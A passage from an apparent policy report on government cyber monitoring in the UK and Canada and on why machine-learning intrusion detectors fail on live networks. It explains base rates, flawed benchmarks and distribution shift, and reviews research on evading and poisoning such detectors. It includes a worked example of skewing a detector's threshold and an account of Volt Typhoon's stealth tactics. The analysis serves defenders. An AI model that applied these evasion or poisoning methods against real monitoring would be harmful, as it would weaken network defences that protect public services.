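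Departments also reported using at least 228 old systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. Departments had rated 28 per cent of these, or about 64, "red", meaning a high likelihood and high impact of problems. One in three cyber security roles was also vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24, according to the watchdog's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, and in several departments more than half the security team's roles were vacant.

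These findings don't show that the Canadian sensors failed. GovAssure rated how well departments managed their security, not how many attacks each sensor caught, and 100,000 sensors probably covered only part of the government's computers. The 58 systems were critical, so they may not be typical. But the British case shows that a government can install well-regarded sensors and still be poor at monitoring. Staff still have to know which machines need a sensor, read the alerts and respond to them.

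The UK's National Cyber Security Centre managed 430 incidents between September 2023 and August 2024 and assessed 89 of them as nationally significant. These figures count only the incidents the centre handled, so they don't measure how quickly departments notice intruders or how many they miss.

The best-known British attacks of that period are better evidence of the harm attacks cause than of how well defenders detect them. The British Library suffered a major attack in October 2023. In June 2024, attackers hit a company that provided laboratory tests to hospitals in south-east London, and two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the IET's *UK government faces growing cyber threat*. Sensors on government computers would not have shown activity inside the company's network, so even excellent monitoring of departments would leave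 public services exposed to attacks on their suppliers.

### What the better defences share

Neither country has published a detection rate that would allow a fair ranking. Canada has the stronger published record, since it has sensors in most federal organisations and its own staff have found several state-sponsored intruders. Wide coverage, quick sharing between departments, and permission to act arranged in advance by officials seem to have helped.

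The evidence is strongest for coverage. The parliamentary committee wrote that sensors "cannot work if they are not deployed", and the intrusions of 2014, 2017 and 2020 all support this. Sharing mattered most after someone had found a threat. While responding to the intrusion at the National Research Council, CSE updated the shared network's blocking rules to stop the same attackers from getting into other departments the same way.

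Needing permission can slow a defence. In the Defence case, CSE could act at once because a ministerial authorisation already covered the department. In 2019, when CSE noticed a foreign state trying to break into a Canadian company that served critical infrastructure, it needed the company's request and a minister's approval before it could act. The committee did not criticise the delay, but warned that a skilled attacker can steal data or damage a system in a "worryingly short period". Machine learning doesn't shorten this delay, which is part of *a*, the time to approve and carry out containment, in the earlier formula for how long a defence takes.

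Canada's central system has also raised privacy concerns. NSIRA found that the network sensors were certain to collect private information, including the contents of emails, but from 2020 CSE's applications to its minister said only that this might happen. Shared Services Canada had not adequately told the roughly 90 organisations on its network that CSE could copy their communications. CSE deletes most of the raw data and keeps network data only if it judges them essential to defence. One permitted reason for keeping them is to develop its capabilities, which would presumably include training detectors.

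Shared Services Canada also told NSIRA that it saw CSE's sensors as "black boxes". At times it could not quickly tell whether CSE's system had blocked something or the network had a fault. The trouble was that CSE didn't tell Shared Services Canada what its defences were doing, whereas "black box" usually describes a machine learning model that nobody can explain. Simple rules would be just as opaque to a network operator who was not allowed to see them. Without that information, a wrong automatic block takes longer to find and undo, so it does more harm.

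There is no published evidence that machine learning explains Canada's better performance. CSE found the Treasury Board intruder once it could see the traffic. It stopped attacks through Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, with blocking tools that looked for that one known weakness. It installed the tools on 11 April 2014, three days after the flaw was publicly disclosed, and 12 departments still lost data to attackers. Acting faster would have helped, but the government first had to decide to install the tools.

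The best Canadian case for looking beyond known threats came in July 2025, when Microsoft disclosed previously unknown flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. CSE's investigators found that attackers had in some cases been exploiting the flaws for weeks. Defenders could not have had signatures for those flaws during that time, and CSE warned that lists of known signs of attack were of limited use against these attackers. A detector of unusual behaviour might have caught some of the intruders sooner, but CSE did not report an early alarm from a model. To show what machine learning adds, CSE could publish how many computer-generated domain names its model blocked before they appeared on any list, and how many of those were harmless.

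## Why detectors that score well in tests can fail on live networks

Governments rarely publish error rates for the detectors they run, but researchers frequently do, and their results are usually excellent, often with more than 99 per cent of attacks caught. An agency that buys a detector based on such a figure is likely to be disappointed, because attacks are very rare on a live network and most tests are easier than live conditions.

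### How rare attacks swamp an accurate detector

Stefan Axelsson set out the arithmetic of what he called the base-rate fallacy in a 2000 paper. In his medical example, as retold in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test wrongly comes back positive for 1 per cent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, one is ill and about 100 healthy people test positive. Even if the test never misses a case, someone with a positive result has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the cybersecurity field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

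The same reasoning gives a formula for a detector's precision. Let *π* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* events, *Nπ* are attacks, and the detector flags *Nπd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *π*) events are harmless, and it flags *N*(1 − *π*)*f* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The detector in the earlier example examines 10 million events a day on a government network and, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, raises about 10,000 false alerts. If 100 of those events are attacks, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. With a detection rate of 99 per cent, the detector also raises 99 true alerts, so its precision is about 1 per cent. The table shows the results at other false positive rates with the same detection rate.

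| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 10 | 91% |

Catching the one remaining attack would hardly change these figures. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate, which here is about 1 in 100,000.

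People still overlook this. *From Detection to Response* (2026), which proposes a learned detector with written explanations, describes a detection rate above 95 per cent and a false positive rate below 5 per cent as critical for preventing alert fatigue. On the example network, a detector that barely met that standard would raise half a million false alerts and 95 real ones a day.

The formula makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is because it treats every event as a separate decision. One attack may produce hundreds of events, which gives the detector several chances to flag it, and an analyst can dismiss a thousand identical false alerts from one faulty printer at once.

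Even so, records from a working security operations centre look much like the example. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined 115.6 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 per cent related to successful attacks. Human-written rules generated these alerts, so the problem is not unique to machine learning.

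Most of the other alerts were technically correct. At least 27 per cent concerned attacks that failed, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched activity that the organisation had a good reason for. The proportions may differ in a ministry, because the centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers and the team had no alerts from software on individual computers. Even with so many alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with them were undetectable from network alerts alone.

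### Clues that exist only in the test data

A government can allow for the base rate if it knows a detector's true false positive rate, but published tests often get that rate wrong. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the previous decade of leading security conferences for ten common errors. Every paper contained at least three. In 90 per cent of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73 per cent, the model had at least partly learned from information it would not have in use, an error called data snooping. The papers were chosen as representative examples, not at random, but they were among the most respected in the field.

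A detector can score well in tests by learning the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they repeated the test with malicious apps from Google's store, the detection rates fell from 96 to 85 per cent for one detector and from 88 to 73 per cent for the other, while their accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The detectors had partly learned to tell where an app came from, and the web address of Google's store was one of the strongest signs they used to identify harmless apps.

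Network datasets can contain clues that help a detector in tests but not on live networks. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found a model that was surprisingly good at recognising cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants hostile code in a web page. The evidence of that attack is normally in the content of messages, but the dataset contained only summaries of connections, such as their length and size. Campos suspects that the model had learned a quirk in how the dataset's makers simulated the attack. If so, it would miss the same attack from a different tool.

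Splitting data at random can inflate a detector's test scores. Researchers commonly shuffle the connection records, train on 70 per cent and test on the rest. But a single password-guessing attack can create thousands of nearly identical records, so the test set can end up full of near-copies of the training examples.

Campos measured how much this matters on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used public dataset, using the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and it reaches 1 only if both are perfect. When the records were split randomly between training and testing, the best models scored 0.997. When Campos held back whole attack campaigns, so that no campaign appeared in both sets, the best score was 0.596, and that model caught only 47 per cent of the attack records. Part of the fall has a different cause, because some of the held-back attacks used tools that the model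 had never seen. Including unfamiliar tools arguably makes the test fairer, since real attackers change tools.

The same study also included tests on a version of the dataset in which other researchers had corrected the many labelling and processing errors. Under the same strict rules, the best model scored 0.949 on this version, with a detection rate of 91 per cent and a precision of 98.9 per cent. Bad data had caused much of the failure, so an agency shouldn't take 0.596 as the limit of machine learning.

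The 98.9 per cent precision is unlikely to carry over to a live network either, because attacks made up about a quarter of the records in the corrected dataset, a far larger share than on the example network. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.3 per cent. On the example network, that rate would produce about 30,000 false alerts a day and 91 real ones, a precision of 0.3 per cent.

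### Taking a detector to another network

Campos's strict test still trained and tested each model on traffic from one simulated network. A government that buys a ready-made detector will use it on a different network from any it was trained on. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it processes in use.

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared how two kinds of detector cope with this. The first, XGBoost, is a standard program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The second, RoBERTa, is a fairly small language model, which they fine-tuned by adjusting less than 1 per cent of its parameters. Since RoBERTa reads text, they wrote out each connection record as a list of named values.

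Atif and Ali used two public datasets that describe network connections with the same 43 features. UNSW-NB15, from an Australian centre, has about 2.4 million records, 4 per cent of them attacks. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, from a Canadian institute, has about 18.9 million records, 12 per cent of them attacks. They drew 50,000 attacks and 50,000 harmless records from each dataset so that the different proportions of attacks would not distort the comparison.

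Atif and Ali first tried to remove features that gave away whether traffic was labeled normal or an attack. One was a packet's "time to live", a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each step across the network. In the Australian data, the normal traffic and the attacks came from different machines, so this counter partly revealed the label. Atif and Ali removed suspicious features in three stages and tested XGBoost after each one.

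| Features removed | Features left | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Also packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Also three features of the connection's settings | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The score on the same network barely changed, while the score on the other network rose from useless to fairly good. A researcher who tested only on the Australian data could not have told these three models apart.

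Atif and Ali then used the 29 remaining features for the full comparison. In the table, "Australian to Canadian" means they trained the model on the Australian data and tested it on the Canadian data.

| Test | XGBoost | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, Australian: F1 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Same network, Canadian: F1 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Australian to Canadian: F1 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Australian to Canadian: detection rate | 87% | 87% |
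| Australian to Canadian: false positive rate | 27% | 78% |
| Canadian to Australian: F1 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Canadian to Australian: detection rate | 4% | 3% |
| Attacks moved 20% towards normal traffic: F1 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| Attacks moved 50% towards normal traffic: F1 | 0.772 | 0.945 |

On the Canadian network, RoBERTa flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 harmless records. Half of the test records were attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.667, slightly higher than RoBERTa's 0.658. XGBoost did much better, but its false positive rate of 27 per cent would still produce about 2.7 million false alerts a day on the example network.

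When trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Australian data, both models missed nearly every attack. Atif and Ali suggest that this is because the Canadian attacks are mostly floods of traffic and password guessing. A model trained on them may learn that attacks are large, and so miss the quieter Australian ones. Atif and Ali did not record which kinds of attack each model missed, so this explanation remains a guess.

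The last two rows of the table show results for evasion, in which an attacker changes an attack so that a detector passes it as harmless. Atif and Ali moved the numbers in each Australian attack record part of the way towards the average harmless record. XGBoost had coped better than RoBERTa with a new network, but it did much worse on these altered records. Both had false positive rates below 1 per cent. XGBoost could process about 5,800 times as many connections per second as RoBERTa, which matters if a detector has to examine all of a department's traffic.

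The study covers only two networks, both simulated, and Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa once for each test, so chance may account for some of the results. They edited records instead of sending real traffic, and an attacker may not be able to produce some of the altered connections. They never tested evasion on an unfamiliar network. They chose the 29 features because that set did best on the Canadian data, which is a form of the data snooping that Arp and colleagues describe. An agency can't choose features that way before it installs a detector unless it already has labelled attacks from its own network, so the score of 0.812 is probably optimistic.

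When Campos trained models on the 2017 dataset and tested them on its 2018 successor, which has similar attacks and the same features, the best one caught 68 per cent of attack records. With the datasets swapped, the best score was 0.459. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that the model with the best results on its own dataset fell to 38 per cent accuracy on another, though that test was unusually harsh because the two datasets shared only seven features. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites losses of up to 30 percentage points for detectors on networks of industrial devices.

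### From the benchmark to real traffic

Few researchers test a detector on traffic from outside its benchmark. Tang, Huynh and colleagues did so in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), using a prototype for a transport college in Ho Chi Minh City. They removed exact duplicates between the training and test data, and their learned detector scored an F1 of 0.970 on the Australian benchmark. They then tested it on 538 events from their own laboratory, of which 105 were attacks.

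The learned detector caught one attack. Suricata, a free signature detector, caught 61 but also raised 97 false alerts. In five further one-minute attack sessions, the learned detector raised no alerts. Yet it flagged 439 of 2,375 connections, or 18 per cent, in ordinary traffic from a few laptops, phones and a tablet, so it did not simply raise too few alerts overall. Nobody had labelled that traffic, so some of those alerts could be correct, but probably not many. The test was very small, and a different model might have done better. Still, the benchmark score had given no sign of the failure.

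A detector can also become outdated on the network where it was trained. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a trial on a large company's public-facing services. In the group of traffic that had changed most, 1,926 of 10,326 recent samples (19 per cent) lay outside the normal range, compared with 39 of 4,265 older ones (0.9 per cent). In *STRAL* (2026), a study of software that screens alerts, 392 of the 695 types of alert in the test stream had not appeared in the data used to fit the model. The paper cautions that new types of alert do not by themselves prove that the underlying activity has changed. They do mean that a model's training data can be out of date even when its network looks the same.

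### What government tests of commercial products found

Commercial detectors train on far more data than academic prototypes, so they might avoid some of these problems. Governments are well placed to test this because companies that want military contracts have a reason to submit their products. The best public evidence comes from the US Navy and the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their published results cover software that recognises malicious files rather than suspicious connections, but the products use the same kinds of machine learning.

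In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four leading products, three of which used machine learning, on 3,536 files at the National Cyber Range, an isolated test network. The products' alerts were nearly always right, but each product caught only 34 to 55 per cent of the malicious files. Two of the products inspected files as they crossed the network, and their performance depended heavily on how a file was sent. One caught 145 of 200 malicious files sent as web downloads but none of the same 200 sent through internal file sharing.

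The Navy then paid for a much larger test, the first of three prize contests called AI ATAC. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. About 1,000 of the malicious files were programs nobody had seen in circulation. The table gives the detection rates.

| | Four learned detectors on the computer | Two signature detectors on the computer | Learned detector on the network | Learned file classifier |
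|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious files | 45–51% | 49% and 65% | 79% | 60% |
| Publicly known malicious programs | 60–88% | 68% and 77% | 91% | 94% |
| Never-before-seen malicious programs | 28–46% | About 4% | 59% | 60% |

These results are the strongest evidence for learned detection that any government has published. On new malicious programs, machine learning did roughly ten times as well as signatures. But one signature product beat all four learned products on the full set of files, which is evidence against replacing signatures. Detection also depended heavily on file type. One learned product caught 79 per cent of malicious programs but no malicious PDF, web page or Office files.

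The results differ greatly from the product reviews that buyers usually see. Bridges, Weber and colleagues point out that AV-Test, a commercial testing company, reported an industry average of 99.8 per cent detection of new malicious files in 2022. Their own 2020 contest may have been too hard. The products had no internet connection, which put any that normally rely on a remote service at a disadvantage, and nobody checked that each malicious file ran properly. Products may also have improved since then.

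All eight detectors had a precision of about 99 per cent or more, but half of the test files were malicious. For their cost estimates, the researchers assumed that only 1.16 per cent of the files a real computer encounters are malicious. At that rate, one product's precision would fall from 99.1 per cent to about 57 per cent, and another's would fall from 99.9 per cent to about 90 per cent. Analysts would therefore have very different numbers of false alarms to check from two products that looked almost equally precise in the test.

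The cost estimates favoured a signature product if every missed file did the same damage, up to $1,000. Machine-learning products were cheaper if 1 per cent of malicious files were new and each of those could cause about $35,500 of damage. Agencies that expect foreign intelligence services to write new tools to attack them therefore have a better reason to pay for machine learning than agencies that mostly face common criminals.

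The Navy's contest produced unusually detailed data. However, the companies took part on condition that the researchers kept the results anonymous, so an agency can't look up the detection rate of a product it is considering.

Later contests were closer to network defence. The second AI ATAC contest was for products that recognise an attacker's campaign from activity on the network, and FireEye won the $500,000 prize, according to the U.S. Navy. In June 2025 the Navy ran a week of tests at the National Cyber Range Complex in Charleston, according to NIWC Atlantic, one of its technical centres. Five companies, chosen from 14 proposals, competed alongside three government tools, and Acalvio and Mission First Cyber won prizes of $100,000 and $50,000 (NAVWAR, 2025). The Navy praised the winners for qualities such as usability, features and technical performance. That may help an agency choose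 between products, but the agency also needs to know what share of attacks each product caught and missed.

### How much better practice helps

Supporters of learned detection can reply that many of these failures come from relying solely on one general detector trained elsewhere. There is good evidence that giving detectors narrower tasks, combining them and using local data all improve results.

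Campos trained separate models, each to detect one kind of attack. On the Canadian dataset, a model that had to name every kind of attack caught 0.2 per cent of the records from distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service from many machines at once. A model trained to detect only these attacks caught 68.4 per cent, though half of its alerts were wrong. For infiltration attacks, specialising raised the detection rate from 18 to 59 per cent. This supports Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow target. Campos did not test the models together, but an agency would need many of them to cover the attacks it faces, and their false alerts would add up.

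One way for an agency to combine detectors is to raise an alert if any of them fires, which catches more attacks. In *Beyond the Hype*, single products caught 34 to 55 per cent of malicious files, almost any pair caught about 60 per cent, and all four together caught 67 per cent. Precision stayed at 96 per cent or higher on the test files, but adding a third or fourth product brought little benefit.

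The alternative is to raise an alert only if the detectors agree, which cuts false alerts. Suppose two detectors on the example network each have a 99 per cent detection rate and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would raise about 98 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, and precision would rise from 1 to 91 per cent. In practice, the gain is smaller because the same odd but harmless event often fools both detectors. Requiring agreement also means the pair cannot catch more attacks than the weaker detector would alone. When Tang and colleagues required Suricata and their learned detector to agree, the pair caught one of 105 attacks.

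Software can also learn how to weigh alerts from many detectors. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tried this at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model identified all 592 attacks with only two false positives. Its precision of 99.7 per cent was far better than that of any single detector discussed here. But the model sorted alerts that other tools had already raised, so it could not have found an attack that triggered none of them.

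A second stage helps because it starts with a much higher base rate. The first detector in the example passes on 99 real alerts and 10,000 false ones. If the improved agents that Tsegai and colleagues built made errors at the same rates as in their experiment, they would escalate about 96 of the real alerts and 117 of the false ones, raising precision from 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The agents might do much worse on a real mixture of alerts, because the experiment had only a few kinds of attack alert. Still, the calculation shows that a detector with 1 per cent precision can be useful if a reliable, inexpensive second stage checks its alerts.

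Training on local data probably helps most, although its benefit is harder to measure. XGBoost scored 0.812 on the Canadian network after training on Australian data, and 0.978 after training on Canadian data. On the Australian network, local training raised the score from 0.073 to 0.997. These gains are probably overstated, because the local tests drew training and test records from the same pool, with the problems that Campos found. Tang and colleagues plan to retrain their detector on traffic from their own campus, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

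Local training also needs labelled attacks, and most agencies have few. A detector trained only on recent traffic may learn too little about attacks to recognise the next one. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) warns that updating a detector on too little evidence can make it worse, even when the agency is right that its traffic has changed. An agency should therefore compare the old and new models on the same recent attacks before switching.

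## How far attackers can deceive learned detectors

Most of the test failures described so far happened without anyone trying to cause them, but a detector on a government network also faces attackers who want to fool it. Researchers can fool many learned detectors by editing the records in a dataset. Fooling them with live traffic is much harder, and intruders usually have simpler ways to avoid notice. That may change, because AI agents have made it easier to test attacks against security products.

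### Evasion, poisoning and what attackers know

In evasion, the attacker looks for a version of the attack that scores below the alert threshold, without changing the detector's rule. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data the detector learns from so that the rule itself gets worse.

An intruder could poison the detector in the earlier example, which raises an alert when web traffic reaches 19 per cent of the connection's capacity. If the intruder's own transfers fell within the training period and raised the average from 13 to 15 per cent and the standard deviation from two to three points, the threshold would rise to 24 per cent, and a jump to 22 per cent would no longer trigger an alert.

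Frequent retraining therefore has mixed effects. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep learning, since an attacker who learns to evade one version may soon face another. But each round of retraining also gives attackers a new chance to corrupt the training data. The robustness studies below all measured evasion, so they don't show how much harm poisoning could do.

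How easily attackers can evade a detector depends largely on what they know about it. In a "white-box" test, the attacker knows the model's structure and internal values. The attacker can then calculate its gradient, which is how quickly the score changes as each input changes, and use it to find the small alteration that lowers the score most. In a "black-box" test, the attacker may see only the detector's decisions, or may have to practise on a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the real one. Studies use these terms differently, so it helps to check each study's definitions. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected published definitions and found that one "white-box" attacker knew the training data while another did not, and that some "black-box" attackers had a model trained for the same task.

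### Editing a dataset and changing real traffic

A detector of suspicious connections receives a list of numbers describing each connection, such as its duration and the bytes it carried. Researchers can edit these numbers in a dataset and see whether the detector's decision changes. An attacker can change them only by sending different traffic, because a sensor calculates them from the traffic.

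Attackers can alter their traffic only in limited ways. They can choose what their own computer sends but not how the victim's server replies. Many of the numbers that describe a connection also depend on each other. A connection that carries 5,000 bytes in 10 seconds has an average rate of 500 bytes a second, and if a researcher changes only the duration to 20 seconds, the record describes an impossible connection. The altered traffic must also still work as an attack, and a flood slowed enough to look normal no longer overwhelms its target.

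Some researchers think that editing datasets, without altering real traffic, is enough to test a detector. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that this works because every change to real traffic eventually changes the numbers the detector receives. A detector that withstands every edit should therefore withstand real attacks too, as long as the researchers searched thoroughly and allowed changes as large as an attacker could make. But many edits match no possible traffic, so when a detector fails, the test does not show whether an attacker could produce traffic with those numbers.

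### What recent robustness studies found

The four main recent studies all changed numbers in datasets. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported the most severe failure. They trained three detectors on about 1.2 million records from a network of internet-connected devices, then shifted the test records slightly in directions likely to cause mistakes. The most accurate detector on unaltered records was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its accuracy fell from 99.98 to 26.8 per cent with the smallest change they tried. About 27 per cent of the test records were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored about the same. A neural network kept 95.5 per cent accuracy against the same alteration, but a stronger method with larger changes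 reduced this to 28.7 per cent.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger. Raj and colleagues altered harmless records as well as attacks, although an attacker doesn't control other people's traffic. Their features included each connection's identification number and timestamp. They acknowledged that their alterations would produce broken network packets.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, got a very different result for the same type of model. Zaro used the corrected version of the 2017 dataset and changed only the 42 of its 82 features that an attacker could plausibly control. The main tests at most roughly doubled a typical value, and Zaro fixed some impossible combinations, such as an average larger than the maximum. The records were still edited, but they were closer to traffic that someone could send. Zaro set every detector's threshold to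 produce a false positive rate of about 1 per cent.

Zaro also tested whether the detector recognised kinds of attack it had not been trained on, which matters more to most agencies. Each test left one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, out of the training data. The table gives detection rates, and its middle column shows the worst result from any of the alterations.

| Detector | Known attacks | Altered versions of known attacks (approximate) | Attack families absent from training |
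|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 91% | 25.8% |
| Transformer neural network | 99.9% | 95% | 22.8% |

The detectors coped well with disguised versions of familiar attacks but badly with unfamiliar ones. Zaro had planned to use the disguised attacks as a substitute for new ones, but found them a poor substitute. The gap remained for two detectors trained only on normal traffic, and a similar gap appeared on the 2018 dataset. A supplier's evidence that its product resists evasion is therefore not evidence that the product will catch a new kind of attack.

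Zaro's figures for known attacks overstate how well the detectors work, as Zaro acknowledges, because the main tests split the records at random between training and testing. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the convolutional network caught 80 per cent of altered attacks, down from 91 per cent. The two tree-based models still caught more than 98 per cent.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) studied an attacker who can't see the detector. Alatawi altered attack records in eight ways to fool one neural network, then tested 15 models on them, including that network. With altered records making up nearly half of the attacks, the average detection rate fell from 87 to 67 per cent. On average, 56 per cent of the altered attacks got through according to the paper's results, but 41 per cent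 according to its abstract. The higher figure fits the fall in detection.

Alatawi also compared defences. Combining ordinary models by vote hardly helped because the models shared the same weaknesses, and 52 to 60 per cent of the altered attacks still got through. Training the models on altered attacks cut the average share that got through to 25 per cent, and combining models trained this way cut it to 3 per cent. However, the test used the same eight kinds of alteration as the training, so an attacker who used a different kind might do much better.

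Simpler models may be harder to fool. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 neural network configurations against an attacker with complete knowledge of the model. Networks with more layers were easier to evade, and networks that used more features generally were too. A simple model did better than deeper ones that had trained on altered attacks. But with 12 features, the smallest network missed 5.4 per cent of unaltered attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent with 30, and some of the 12-feature models were also easier to fool than those with 30.

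These studies don't support a general ranking of detectors. XGBoost was among the strongest models in Zaro's tests, but it did far worse than a language model when Atif and Ali edited attack records to look more like normal traffic. An agency would learn more about how well its own detector resists deception from a red team sending real traffic than from these studies.

### Detecting attempts at evasion

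Another approach is to check the traffic for signs of tampering. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, built two such checks for detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like. They tested the checks on traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers, divided into groups of 235 packets.

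| | Altered groups caught | False alarms on unaltered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Check on data held in memory | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 2 of 39,058 (0.005%) |
| Check on data saved as packet files | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) | 1 of 1,342 (0.07%) |

Even these low false alarm rates would produce many false alarms on a large network. If a government network carried a million such groups a day, the in-memory check would raise about 51 false alarms and the check on saved files about 745. If ten of the groups came from real evasion attempts, about 16 per cent of the in-memory check's alerts would be correct, compared with 1 per cent for the check on saved files. Analysts would have to investigate these alerts in addition to the main detector's. The estimate for the check on saved files is very rough because it depends on a single false alarm.

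The in-memory check also did much worse than its average on two kinds of attack on one device, a smart light bulb, catching only 28 and 24 per cent of the altered traffic. Both checks test for the one kind of change that a known evasion method makes, so an attacker who knew about them could make a different kind of change. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker didn't know about them.

Their most useful result may be the accidental finding that saving the altered traffic as ordinary packet files and reading it back removed much of the disguise. Packet files record times in order and in whole microseconds, which partly undid the changes, so the original detector's scores returned nearly to those for the undisguised attack. The check on saved files therefore mostly caught attacks that the original detector would probably have caught anyway. The result applies to one evasion method, but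 it is direct evidence that an evasion that works on a dataset may not work in network traffic.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and his co-authors, from universities and technology companies, argue that real attackers rarely use gradients because simpler tactics work. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose learned detector looks for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples, which were sent to human experts. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

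This fits Zaro's result well. If a detector is much worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks than disguised ones, an attacker gains more by using an unfamiliar attack than by calculating a subtle disguise.

The evidence is incomplete, though, because the experts saw only pages about which the detector was unsure, not those it confidently passed as harmless. An evasion that works perfectly is also unlikely to appear in a database of incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this and say of the claim in their title, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

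Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers will choose the route that takes the least time and money, but that researchers have mostly ignored what evasion requires. Of the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, they found 88 on attacks against machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in money. Researchers usually count how many times an attacker has to query a detector, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

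Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam defence has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and an attacker has to get past all of them, often without learning which one blocked an attempt. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, intrusion detectors are similarly hard to study because they are internal systems that outsiders can't query.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine learning, mostly from a public collection of case studies. In some, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. These cases show that an attack is possible, but an agency setting its budget also needs to know how likely one is.

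### Intruders who look like administrators

The clearest example of a simpler route is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies reported that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Because the group's choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, the agencies judged that it was preparing to reach industrial equipment and disrupt essential services in a crisis.

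Volt Typhoon used little malicious software. It logged in with genuine accounts and used administrative tools already on the network, a practice known as "living off the land". It also routed its connections through hijacked home and small-office routers to hide their origin. Signatures for malicious files can't detect this activity, and administrators legitimately use the same tools to make changes that would look alarming from anyone else.

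Anomaly detection has a better chance, but it is limited because some administrators' sessions look as unusual as an intruder's. Suppose administrators hold 2,000 sessions a day, and 5 per cent of these look at least as unusual as the intruder's. Any threshold low enough to catch the intruder will also flag about 100 harmless sessions every day. A better algorithm can't separate the two groups if nothing in the detector's data distinguishes them, but other kinds of data might help, such as a record of approved maintenance work or of which computer each administrator normally uses.

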